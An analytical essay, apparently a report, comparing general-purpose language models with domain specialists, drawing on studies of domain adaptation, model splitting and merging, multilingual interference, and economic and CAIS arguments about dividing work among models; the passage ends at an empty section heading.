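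OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and BloombergGPT soon looked like a poor investment. Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two later that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent without any worked examples on ConvFinQA, which asks a series of connected questions requiring calculations from company reports. BloombergGPT scored 43 per cent. It was still slightly better than GPT-4 at identifying the names of people and companies in financial documents.

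GPT-4 almost certainly had many times as many parameters as BloombergGPT and far more training compute, so this result doesn't prove that general models are better, though people often cite it as proof. A cap on size would take away part of GPT-4's advantage. BloombergGPT had earlier outperformed general models closer to its own size. That is nearer to the comparison Claim 3 needs, although better training text could explain the result as easily as specialisation. Nearly half of BloombergGPT's training text was also general rather than financial.

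In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model trained further on medical questions, scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 without training it further on medicine. Using a method called Medprompt, they showed the model similar solved questions, had it write out its reasoning, asked each question several times with the answer options in a different order, and took the most common answer. Some of the gain therefore came from extra computation for each question, which a specialist model could also use.

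Jeong and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024). They compared each medical model with the general model of the same size from which it was made, and chose the best prompt for each separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models were better in 12.1 per cent of comparisons, worse in 38.2 per cent and about equal in the rest.

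### Specialists made from general models

Adapted specialists have done better in more recent studies. In July 2025, Google reported that a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, its medical adaptation of a general model, scored 87.7 per cent on the same kind of licensing questions. That was within three points of DeepSeek-R1, which has about 25 times as many total parameters.

Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, tested whether specialisation matters less in larger models. They started with four sizes of Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 model, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and trained copies further on Portuguese web pages. The general copies made one pass through about 58 billion tokens on all subjects. The specialists had the same compute budget, enough for seven passes through 8.4 billion tokens of legal,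 medical or accounting text.

On Brazilian professional exams, the specialists assigned a higher probability to the correct answers than the general models did, at all four sizes and in all three subjects. The researchers had expected this advantage to shrink as the models got larger, but the gap in perplexity did not clearly grow or shrink in law, and it seemed to widen in medicine and accounting. The researchers caution that the web contained much less good text on medicine and accounting than on law, so their filters had to let in pages that were only loosely relevant.

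In law, the specialist's compute advantage grew with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the legal specialist reached its best score with 1.6 times less compute than the general model needed to reach its own best. At 14 billion, it needed 4.3 times less.

| Model size | Legal specialist's best point | Ratio | General copy's best point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 33.6 billion tokens (4 passes) | 1.6 | about 54 billion tokens |
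| 14 billion | 12.6 billion tokens (1.5 passes) | 4.3 | about 54 billion tokens |

The last column, calculated by multiplying the other two figures, shows why the ratio grew. The general copies peaked near the end of their run at both sizes, but the larger specialist peaked sooner than the smaller one. It may have learned faster, or it may have begun to overfit sooner, as Lovelace and colleagues found larger models do when they repeat text. The general copies might have kept improving with a longer run.

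The test also can't separate the effect of interference from that of a shortage of legal text. At its best point, the 14-billion-parameter specialist had trained on 12.6 billion tokens of legal text, counting repeats, while the general copy had trained on only about 8 billion. The result is good evidence that a developer with little compute who is interested in one subject should use that compute on the subject, but much weaker evidence that the general copy lacked room for legal knowledge.

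Malaquias Junior and colleagues also cite Meta's Code Llama, an older case with a larger effect. After further training on 500 billion tokens of code, its 7-billion-parameter version matched the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at programming. Matching a model ten times its size is a serious point in favour of specialists. But Code Llama also beat coding models that other developers had trained from scratch, so it supports adapting a general model more than it supports Claim 3.

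Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, point out that the Portuguese study measured only probabilities on multiple-choice questions, which indicate little about the quality of written answers. They adapted eight Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters to German medicine and compared each with the next larger general model in the same family. An AI judge chose between the two models' answers to 216 medical prompts, with a score of 0.5 meaning the two were level.

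| Adapted model | Larger general model | Score before adaptation | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 7 billion | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14 billion | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Adaptation narrowed the gap in all three cases, but none of the smaller models caught up with a general model about twice its size. The larger model had no extra training on German medical text, so adapting it too would probably have widened the gap again. However, the judge rated the adapted Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters slightly below the unadapted version.

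Some of the gain was also only in style. The judge's preferences reached 90 per cent of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but Doll and colleagues found the same pattern in a measure of word choice that needed no judge. A partly trained medical model can therefore pick up a doctor's style before it learns the facts. No physicians checked the answers.

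Adapting a model can also damage its existing abilities. *Juru* (2024) describes a Brazilian general model that was adapted to law. The model's score on law exams peaked at 72.0 per cent after 3.78 billion tokens, but its score on other subjects was highest, at 68.8 per cent, before the legal training began. Doll and colleagues found no severe loss of this kind, perhaps because they merged each adapted model with its original. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer Brazilian model adapted to Portuguese and law, argues that smaller specialised models can be a cheaper way to get competitive results. That model still learned from general text and from examples of chat and code.

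### OpenAI's coding models

OpenAI sold coding models alongside its general ones until 2026, which allows a comparison at a much larger scale. GPT-5.4, a general model, incorporated the coding skills of GPT-5.3-Codex but didn't beat it on every test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives the figures for the first two models, and its *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives those for the third.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.4, March | GPT-5.5, April |
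| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | 56.8% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 77.3% | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 74.0% | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| GDPval (tasks from 44 occupations) | 70.9% | 83.0% | 84.9% |

Simian Words was slightly early in saying that GPT-5.4 had overtaken Codex, because the coding model was still two points ahead on command-line work. GPT-5.5 took that lead a month later. By May, OpenAI's *Codex Models* recommended GPT-5.5, a general model, for most coding. On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5.3-Codex in April 2027 and named another general model, GPT-6 Sol, as its replacement.

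GPT-5.3-Codex was only slightly specialised. It matched the general GPT-5.2 on GDPval, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* presented it as a step towards "a single, general-purpose agent". The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* notes that GPT-5.3 had no general version, so the coding model was for a time the newest in the main series. OpenAI seems to have folded it back into its general line.

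OpenAI ran the tests itself and doesn't publish model sizes, and a later model should be better anyway. But the comparison does show that adding other professional work didn't force OpenAI to accept worse coding for more than about a month. The general models also improved at mathematics, from 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 35.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. For law, the GPT-5.4 announcement quotes a customer's result of 91 per cent on BigLaw Bench, a test of legal work, but gives no score for a specialist legal model.

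OpenAI still uses separate names for a few models. Its *Changelog* for August 2026 lists GPT-5.6-Cyber alongside new access levels for approved security teams. A company could have good reasons to restrict such a model to approved users even if a general model were just as capable.

### Models that are separate for other reasons

GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, another of OpenAI's coding models, handles only text and responds almost instantly. Programmers who want suggestions as they type may prefer it to a better but slower model. Speed matters even more in a car, where the software has to react within a fraction of a second on a computer that fits in the vehicle.

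Scientific models often have entirely different inputs and outputs. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the positions of its atoms. GraphCast, also from DeepMind, takes two snapshots of the world's weather six hours apart and predicts the next one. It then feeds its predictions back in to forecast ten days ahead, which takes less than a minute on a single chip. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, fewer than one expert in Kimi K2.

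These models are the clearest successes of specialisation in AI. Their developers built them for data that general language models handled badly or not at all, not because of a limit on model size. Even a much larger general model would be a slow and expensive way to forecast the weather. A general model can also use these specialist models as tools.

### Interference as models grow

Languages are a better test of interference than professions because researchers can add them one at a time. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained models of a fixed size on increasing numbers of languages. Languages with little text benefited at first from related ones, but average accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 71.8 per cent with 7 languages to 67.7 per cent with 100. Larger models recovered much of the loss.

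In 2023, Shaham and colleagues studied what causes interference between languages in translation models. They found serious interference mainly when a model was very small for the amount of training data. Ordinary models with fewer than a billion parameters were large enough to avoid most of it, and training on one language then tended to improve translation in others.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta described the balance with a formula. They trained models of between 8 million and 30 billion parameters on pairs of data types, such as speech and text. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens in total, the loss was

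average loss when training on each type alone − C + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

C is the most the two types can help each other, and the last two terms measure how much they interfere with each other. This interference shrinks as the model and its training set grow, so if C is positive, joint training works better than separate training beyond some size. For speech and text, the researchers predicted a crossover at about 28 billion parameters. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on both, and it outperformed separate speech and text models.

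Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues put a price on extra languages in *ATLAS* (2025), a study of models with up to 8 billion parameters. To cover twice as many languages equally well, a developer needs about 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text. Going from one language to ten takes 3.3 doublings, so by the same rule the model has to be

1.18^3.3 ≈ 1.7 times as large

Nobody has tested whether the same rule holds for medicine, law and other professional subjects in models with trillions of parameters. If it held, splitting a general model into ten specialists under a size cap would help each subject about as much as making the general model 1.7 times as large. For a dense model with 1 trillion parameters, that increase would reduce the loss by less than 0.006, or about 0.3 per cent, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula.

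The Portuguese study is the main evidence against this, since its specialists kept their lead up to 14 billion parameters. But that is small by current standards, and the study's general copies also had less text on each subject. Loss is also an average over all text, and obscure facts make up little of that text. A cap on model size could therefore leave a general model's reasoning almost unharmed but still prevent it from learning many facts that appear on only a few web pages.

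## Splitting one model into specialists during training

A developer that runs into a cap on model size can start by training one shared model, then copy it partway through and train each copy on its own subject. The simplest argument for specialists assumes a complete split from the start, because that appears to save the most computation.

### The N²/k argument

The software developer Colin Percival makes this argument in a blog post, *Generalist AI doesn't scale* (2024). A model with N parameters needs a number of training inputs proportional to N, or it will memorise them instead of learning general patterns. Each input takes computation proportional to N, so the cost of training grows as N². Percival proposes replacing the model with k specialists that have N/k parameters each and train on 1/k of the inputs:

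k × (N/k)² = N²/k

Under the compute-optimal rule, a dense general model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A specialist with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so ten of them together need a tenth of the general model's compute. A developer who used all of the general model's compute could train ten specialists with 316 billion parameters each, or 3.2 trillion in total.

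Percival suggests adding a "dispatcher", a model that has just enough knowledge to send each question to the right specialist. He accepts that something is lost when no model covers both biochemistry and modern art, but he expects one specialist to be enough for most questions.

The arithmetic assumes that subjects have nothing in common. In reality, a medical model and a legal model both need grammar, arithmetic and common sense, and under Percival's plan each would have to learn them separately from its own share of the text. Suppose that a share s of the general model's parameters holds what every subject needs. To match the general model, each specialist needs all of that plus its own tenth of the rest. Ten specialists then cost

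10 × (s + (1 − s)/10)²

times as much as the general model. If s is zero, the result is 0.1, as Percival calculates. If s is 20 per cent, it is 0.78, and above 24 per cent the specialists cost more than the general model.

An MoE model reduces training compute by the same amount without a split. With 1 trillion total parameters, a tenth of them active, and 20 trillion tokens, it needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exactly as much as Percival's ten specialists, and all of the text still trains one model. The N²/k argument therefore supports sparsity better than it supports separate models.

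### Sixteen copies of one model

*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) measured how long models should train together before they separate. The researchers started with a large collection of filtered web pages. Software turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped similar passages into 16 clusters of roughly equal size. The clusters are only loosely subjects, since nobody chose them to match professions.

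Training has a shared stage and an independent stage. One model first trains on D tokens from all the clusters. The developer then makes K copies, here 16, and trains each on D′ tokens from its own cluster, with no further contact between them. The whole budget, in tokens, is

D + K × D′

For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of 720 billion tokens, the researchers used 340 billion for the shared stage. That left 380 billion, or about 24 billion for each copy. Each finished specialist had trained on about 364 billion tokens, roughly half as many as a single model trained on the full budget.

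When someone asks a question, a simple program compares it with the 16 clusters and passes it to the specialist for the nearest one. For longer documents, the program uses the first 32 tokens, about 24 words. In a test on 10,000 documents, it found the right cluster this way for 88 per cent of them.

Seto and colleagues trained models with between 100 million and 2.7 billion parameters and fitted a formula for a specialist's loss on its own cluster:

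L = E₀ + E_Δ + A/(D′^α₁ + cD^α₂) + B/N^κ

E₀ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the last term is the loss caused by limited size, as in the Chinchilla formula. The term with A shrinks as the model trains on more text, and c helps to set how much a shared token counts compared with one from the model's own cluster. The new part is E_Δ, an extra loss from having to cover every subject at once:

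E_Δ = E_p / [(1 + (N/N_s)^γ₁) × (1 + (D′/D_s)^γ₂)]

The other letters are fitted constants. E_Δ shrinks as the copy trains longer on its own subject and as the model gets larger. According to this formula, crowding would do no lasting harm to a large enough general model. The researchers chose a formula with this property before fitting it, so this isn't an independent finding.

The formula is accurate within the range tested. When fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, it predicted the 2.7-billion-parameter model's losses on one cluster with an average error of 0.012.

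### When splitting starts to pay

Suppose that the shared model has trained for a while and the developer can afford a few more tokens. Spending them on shared training gives every subject the benefit of all of them. If the developer splits the model instead, each subject gets only a sixteenth. Splitting starts to pay when

K × ∂L/∂D = ∂L/∂D′

One token from a specialist's own subject has to lower the specialist's loss as much as 16 tokens of mixed text would. The clusters are about equal in size, so 16 mixed tokens already include one from that subject on average. Splitting therefore helps only if a legal model learns more from one legal token alone than from that same token plus 15 on other subjects. This requires the other 15 to do net harm, which is the interference described in the previous section.

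Part of this harm may be easy to reverse. Test scores for Seto and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter specialists rose sharply in the first few thousand steps after the split, then improved at about the same rate as an ordinary model's. This suggests that the benefit comes more from a quick adjustment to a narrower subject than from faster learning over the long run.

The best time to split the model depends on the developer's total budget, so the developer needs to know that budget in advance. With a larger budget, the best plan was to continue shared training after the condition was met, because all 16 copies would inherit the improvement.

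### The phonebook test

To isolate the effect of limited capacity, the researchers also trained a very small model, with 12.9 million parameters, to memorise two phonebooks of 80,000 entries, each entry pairing a random six-letter name with a random 22-digit number. They varied how many entries the phonebooks shared and when in training the model split into two copies, one for each phonebook.

When the phonebooks were identical, more shared training was always better. When they had half their entries or none in common, accuracy peaked with the shared stage taking 20 to 40 per cent of the computation. Accuracy fell towards zero with longer shared stages, which the researchers attribute to the model's limited capacity. When they doubled the training time, copies that split at the beginning also memorised everything.

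The model may have run out of room because most of its 12.9 million parameters were outside its layers. Each 22-digit number contains 73 bits of information, so two phonebooks with no shared entries contain 11.7 million bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, 12.9 million parameters could store more than twice that. But six layers of the width used here normally have only about 4.7 million parameters, and the rest may be in the table that converts tokens into numbers. If so, the layers could store about 9.4 million bits, enough for one phonebook but not for two.

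Random phone numbers are the best possible case for splitting, because knowing one doesn't help with another. The researchers saw a similar pattern in web text when they trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on pairs of clusters, with 90 billion tokens for each pair. As the shared stage got longer, loss mostly rose for pairs that were moderately or very different, but fell for the most similar pair. Splitting mathematics from physics would therefore probably do more harm than splitting mathematics from celebrity news.

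### The accuracy results

With 16 clusters, specialists split from a 1.3-billion-parameter model at the start of training did much worse than one model trained on everything, at budgets of 120, 240 and 360 billion tokens. With about 40 billion tokens of shared training before the split, the specialists matched the general model, and with more shared training they did better. Percival's complete split therefore did badly here even though each specialist had as many parameters as the general model, rather than a sixteenth as many.

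Every system in the main comparison had the same training compute, enough to train a dense model with 6.7 billion parameters on about 140 billion tokens. The average below covers eight tests of reading, science, common sense and general knowledge. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions.

| System | Parameters stored | Average | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
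| One model of 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 62.3% | 39.3% | 35.6% |
| Sixteen specialists of 1.3 billion | 20.8 billion | 64.3% | 42.8% | 37.0% |
| One model of 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 64.2% | 40.7% | 37.4% |
| Sixteen specialists of 2.7 billion | 43.2 billion | 65.6% | 45.8% | 38.5% |
| One model of 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 65.1% | 42.1% | 38.7% |

The specialists matched or slightly beat a single model 2 to 2.5 times the size of each one, and they needed less computation to answer a question. But the improvement was small on MMLU, a test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, where one might expect specialists to gain the most. The ARC-Challenge score also raised the average for the 2.7-billion-parameter specialists considerably. The 6.7-billion-parameter model beat them on four of the eight tests, though by only 0.02 points on one.

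Specialisation more clearly improved the models' predictions of specialised text. Compared with a single 1.3-billion-parameter model, the specialists lowered perplexity by an average of 9.3 per cent across five domains. The largest improvement was in legal text, from 5.76 to 4.85, and the smallest in mathematics problems, from 8.14 to 7.81.

Seto and colleagues claim that at large budgets an unsplit model would need up to 50 times as much text to match the specialists' loss. The figure is so high mostly because a small model gains little from more text once it has trained on a lot. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited text adds only about 0.096 to the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 720 billion tokens. A 9.3 per cent fall in perplexity equals a fall of 0.098 in loss, which is more than even unlimited extra text would provide.

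According to the same formula, making the model about 2.8 times as large would provide it. This estimate is rough because the formula's data came from different text, but it is close to the ratio in the benchmark results. A developer that could enlarge its model would do that instead of collecting 50 times as much text, so the factor of 50 matters only when the developer can't, as in Simian Words's scenario.

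### Sixteen times the storage

Comparing sixteen 1.3-billion-parameter specialists with one general model of that size is the right test of Claim 3 if the cap applies to each model separately. If total memory is limited, the specialists should be compared with a single 20.8-billion-parameter model, which Seto and colleagues didn't test. The largest single model in their experiments had 6.7 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the combined total for the 2.7-billion-parameter specialists.

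They also didn't compare the specialists with an MoE model of equal total size. An experiment in an appendix uses MoE models, but it compares sixteen copies with a single copy. Each copy has 3.8 billion total parameters, 700 million of them active. The sixteen together store about 61 billion parameters, and their perplexity was on average 2.2 per cent lower than the single copy's. Most clusters improved by less than the average. One improved by 12 per cent, and without it the average gain falls to 1.4 per cent.

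This is a small gain for sixteen times the storage. A developer with room for 61 billion parameters could instead put them all in one MoE model and keep the same number active. Kimi Team's tests suggest that this would help considerably, since making the pool of experts six times as large cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.69. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly at this size, so it remains untested whether separate specialists are the best use of the memory.

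It isn't always necessary to store all sixteen specialists. The researchers tried keeping only the seven whose clusters best matched the benchmark questions. With 120 billion tokens of shared training, the average score fell from 61.5 to 61.0 per cent. When they chose the specialists based only on MMLU, it fell to 59.6 per cent.

### Larger models need more shared training

Larger models need more shared training before a split improves results, and for the smaller models the amount needed grows roughly in proportion to size. Larger models should also spend more of a given training budget on the shared stage. This is probably because a larger model can learn more subjects before they start to interfere with each other, so it can benefit from mixed text for longer. Specialists with only 125 million parameters beat a general model even without shared training, provided the total training budget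 was large.

The 1.3-billion-parameter specialists needed about 40 billion shared tokens to match a general model, or about 31 tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 31 trillion shared tokens, which is twice the size of Kimi K2's training set and a large part of the usable text on the web. This extrapolates across a factor of almost 800 in model size, so the conclusion that larger models need more shared training is more reliable than the exact figure. Seto and colleagues publish the allowed ranges for some of the constants in their formula but not the fitted values, so outsiders can't use it to make a better estimate.

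The result gives developers little reason to split today's largest models. A developer that can still add parameters keeps raising the point at which splitting becomes worthwhile. If model size were capped, however, the training budget could keep growing, and the model would then be trained on more tokens per parameter every year. It would eventually reach the splitting point, if there were enough text.

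This is the best evidence so far that a cap would favour specialists. However, they would be trained as one general model for roughly half of the total budget, and the gain would probably be modest. If Longpre and colleagues' rule for languages also holds for subjects, a model covering sixteen subjects has to be about 1.18⁴ ≈ 1.9 times as large as a model covering one, which is close to what the Apple specialists gained.

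### Joining the parts again

Training copies that never exchange updates is an extreme form of DiLoCo, and it was also originally done to reduce communication between chips. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) split a partly trained model into eight copies and trained each on a different domain, such as court opinions or web text. To predict the next token, the system averages the copies' predictions, giving more weight to those that have predicted the text so far most accurately.

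With 1.3 billion parameters per copy, this system had a perplexity of 14.6 across 16 domains, compared with 16.3 for a single model trained for the same number of steps. The copies also trained a third faster because they didn't have to wait for one another. But the system had eight times as many parameters, and running all the copies took eight times as much computation.

Li and colleagues checked whether the extra parameters alone explained the improvement by training another eight copies in the same way, but on text divided at random. These copies had a perplexity of 18.9, worse than the single model's, so the division by subject mattered. The Apple experiments lack this control, which is useful but still doesn't show how one larger model would have performed.

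Results were best when about 40 to 60 per cent of the computation went to shared training. Specialists with no shared stage did nearly as well as those with one on their eight training domains (13.3 against 13.0), but fell further behind on eight new ones (17.8 against 16.3). Shared training therefore matters most for subjects that no specialist covers. Specialists whose shared stage used only JavaScript code still did better than an ordinary model.

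In a larger test with 64 specialists, the system matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had used 2.5 times as much computation. But the system stored 22.4 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as that model.

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) combined separately trained copies of one model into a single MoE model. They started with Meta's general-purpose Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and trained one copy each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. In each layer, they used the feed-forward blocks of the three copies and the original as four experts, and averaged all the other parameters. They then trained the combined model on all the subjects so that a router could learn to choose among the experts.

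That last stage repaired serious damage from the separate training. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the coding copy scored only 29.9 per cent, down from the original model's 58.5. Across all subjects, the rejoined model averaged 47.9, compared with 43.4 for the same copies combined by Branch-Train-Merge. It also beat a four-expert MoE model trained jointly from the same starting point, which scored 46.3 on the same data and 47.3 with slightly more computation. Part of its lead over the jointly trained model came from efficiency, because training separately let the copies process about twice as much text in the same computing time.

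### Parts from different owners

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder case, in which the owners of private text won't share it even for the final stage. Each owner starts with the same public 7-billion-parameter model and adds one new expert to each layer. Owners train only the new experts and their rows of the router, keeping the public expert and the attention layers fixed so that the separately trained parts remain compatible. Someone can later combine these parts into one MoE model without access to the private text, and can still remove any owner's part afterwards.

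In a test with public text and three specialised collections, the combined model averaged 47.8, while a joint MoE model with the same training computation scored 46.3. With twice the computation, the joint model could train on all the text and scored 51.5. Separate training therefore gave better scores when computation was scarce, but keeping the data secret meant a lower score when computation was plentiful.

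Shi and colleagues also tested something close to Percival's dispatcher, in which a language model read each question and sent it to one specialist. Two versions of this setup averaged 40.8 and 40.0, below the 42.5 that the mathematics specialist scored when it answered every question. The combined model can draw on several specialists within one answer and choose different ones in different layers, which probably explains much of the difference between it and the dispatcher.

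Text can leak through the combined model even if its owner never shares it directly. When the researchers tried to extract passages from the mathematics collection, they recovered 0.7 per cent of the sampled documents from the combined model, compared with 0.1 per cent from a model that had never trained on the collection. A hospital with patient records would therefore need stronger protection.

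### Separate training after the general stage

A finished general model is usually trained further on selected subjects and examples of good answers, and with reinforcement learning. Interference is a practical problem at this stage because each new round of training can damage skills learned in an earlier one. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety (refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones), then joined them with a small router.

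| Training method | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Separate experts, joined | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Joint retraining, final stages only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
| Joint retraining, including the middle stage | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |

The joined model scored within 1.5 points of full joint retraining, but it had the advantage of being larger. The jointly trained models were dense models with 7 billion parameters, while the joined model had five experts in every layer and used all five for each token. When it used only two, its overall score fell to 38.8. Training on the subjects separately preserved safety training, but joint training scored almost ten points higher on code.

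The work saved on updates is a stronger argument for separate training. If training on one subject takes one unit of work, a developer that adds ten subjects one at a time and retrains on everything after each addition does 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. Training one new expert for each subject takes ten units, plus a little for the router. The experts don't each have to learn language again, because they all start from a finished general model.

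The specialists still needed general examples. When Morrison and colleagues trained a mathematics specialist only on worked mathematics examples, it scored 33.6 in mathematics. Adding general conversation and instructions raised the score to 41.9. For the code specialist, the added material barely changed the code score (50.0 without it and 49.3 with it) but prevented large losses in other areas.

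*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on building a company's own language model, describes using reinforcement learning to train a model on several subjects at once. The model became worse at following strict instructions while it improved at other tasks. The developers therefore trained three copies separately, one each for following instructions, calling other software and general use, and blended their parameters into one model.

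Blending works less well when the copies are too specialised. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), narrowly trained copies became worse than the original model outside their own subjects, and no blend of two copies matched both specialists. Copies trained on mixtures of the subjects were much easier to combine, and a wide range of their blends did well on both tasks.

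The developers in these experiments split a model temporarily and then recombined the parts, much as Moonshot AI did with the nine versions behind Kimi K3. In Morrison and colleagues' version, the parts remain replaceable, so a better coding expert can replace an old one without affecting the model's mathematical ability. But a developer who replaces the underlying general model must retrain every expert, and so loses the saving.

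## Systems that divide work among several models

A team of models could handle a wider range of tasks than any one of its members, just as a hospital's staff can treat more conditions than any one doctor. Whether the team beats a single general model depends on how much its members gain by specialising and how much they lose when they pass work to one another. Economists have studied the same trade-off among people.

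### Why people specialise

Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits how finely people divide their work. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists usually stops the process sooner. In their model all workers start out identical, and a product requires many tasks, every one of which somebody has to do. Each worker divides her time between learning tasks and doing them. In a team of n people she handles only 1/n of the tasks, so she has n times as long to learn and practise each one. Output per person, after coordination costs, is then

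k × n^θ − C(n)

Here k rises with general knowledge, θ measures how much time spent learning a task raises output, and C(n) is the coordination cost per person, which grows with team size. As an invented example, let k be 10, θ be 0.5 and C(n) be n − 1.

| Team size | Output per person | Coordination cost per person | Net output per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 9 | 22.6 |
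| 25 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 49 | 21.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The best team has 25 members. If only ten people are available, the size of the market limits the team, but in any town of more than 25 people, coordination does. Doubling the coordination cost shrinks the best team to six, and doubling k enlarges it to 100. Becker and Murphy use the effect of knowledge to explain why specialisation has grown over time. They estimate that at most 15 per cent of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75 per cent in the United States by the time they wrote.

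In this economic model, workers gain from specialising because each has to spend her own time learning. Copies of a trained AI model don't have to do that, so the economic model doesn't support a move to specialist AI as AI models learn more.

A cap on model size is a closer counterpart to the brain's limited capacity, although the evidence on crowding suggests that the cap would mostly affect knowledge of obscure facts. There is also a reason to specialise models that doesn't apply to people. A surgeon's knowledge of tax law doesn't make each operation more expensive, but extra parameters in a dense model increase the compute needed for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) design avoids much of that extra compute.

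Some of the difficulty of coordinating people comes from shirking and from team members who hold out for a larger share of the proceeds. Copies of a model draw no wages, so those problems should mostly disappear, but misunderstandings remain. Becker and Murphy point out that most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. A program that sends questions to specialist models has the same difficulty choosing the right one. Historians who each studied only a few years would constantly need one another's help, because events depend on what came before, and many jobs that people give to AI have parts that depend on each other in a similar way.

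When specialists find it hard to coordinate, one person sometimes trains in both fields. Economists who study law increasingly take law degrees, but joint degrees with medicine are rarer because medical training costs more. A developer pays for joint training only once, not for each copy of the model, so by this reasoning developers should usually train one model in both specialities.

### Forecasts of modular AI

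The best-known forecast of AI as a collection of separate systems, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), came before the large general models. It describes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task and together can do anything a single general system could. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection can keep growing. Drexler was arguing against the common assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals.

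He also suggests how such a collection could find the right service for a task. Software would represent each task and each service as a list of numbers, arranged so that a service is close to the tasks it does well. An algorithm he cites could pick 100 close matches from more than 10 million entries in milliseconds. If no service were close enough, a development service would train a new one.

Drexler prefers this arrangement for reasons of safety and ordinary engineering practice. Developers can test components separately, control what information each one receives, and have independent systems check one another's proposals. None of this requires a limit on model size, or even narrow models. Drexler argues that a service can have broad knowledge of the world and still do only one job, as a translation system does. A general model that a company uses only for translation would count as such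 a service.

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo agrees with Drexler that AI services may take over most intellectually difficult jobs before any single system can do nearly everything, but he doubts they would stay competitive with a unified system for long. He argues that many complex tasks don't separate into parts. His example is the essay itself, which he wrote while keeping in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and revising it as he went. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so he thinks services that need similar abilities would be more efficient as one system. Whatever combines the services would also need a broad understanding of the world, so it would itself be a general system.

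Language models have mostly borne out Ngo's point about shared abilities. A single model now translates, summarises and writes code, services that Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide. He has since accepted that this weakens his argument that putting everything into one system would be needlessly complicated, but he doesn't think it settles the matter. He was right that people would mostly use AI for bounded tasks.

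In a simpler version of the forecast, an AI system is organized like a company, with a manager program that gives each task to a model built for it. In chess, for example, ChatGPT often made illegal moves in 2023, but connecting it to Stockfish, a free chess program, would have produced a chatbot that could beat any human player. A much larger language model might learn to play well, but there is little point in training it to do so when it can call Stockfish. This example strongly supports giving models tools, but it is much weaker support for splitting medicine and law between separate models, because neither field has an equivalent of a chess program.

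### Small models for routine steps

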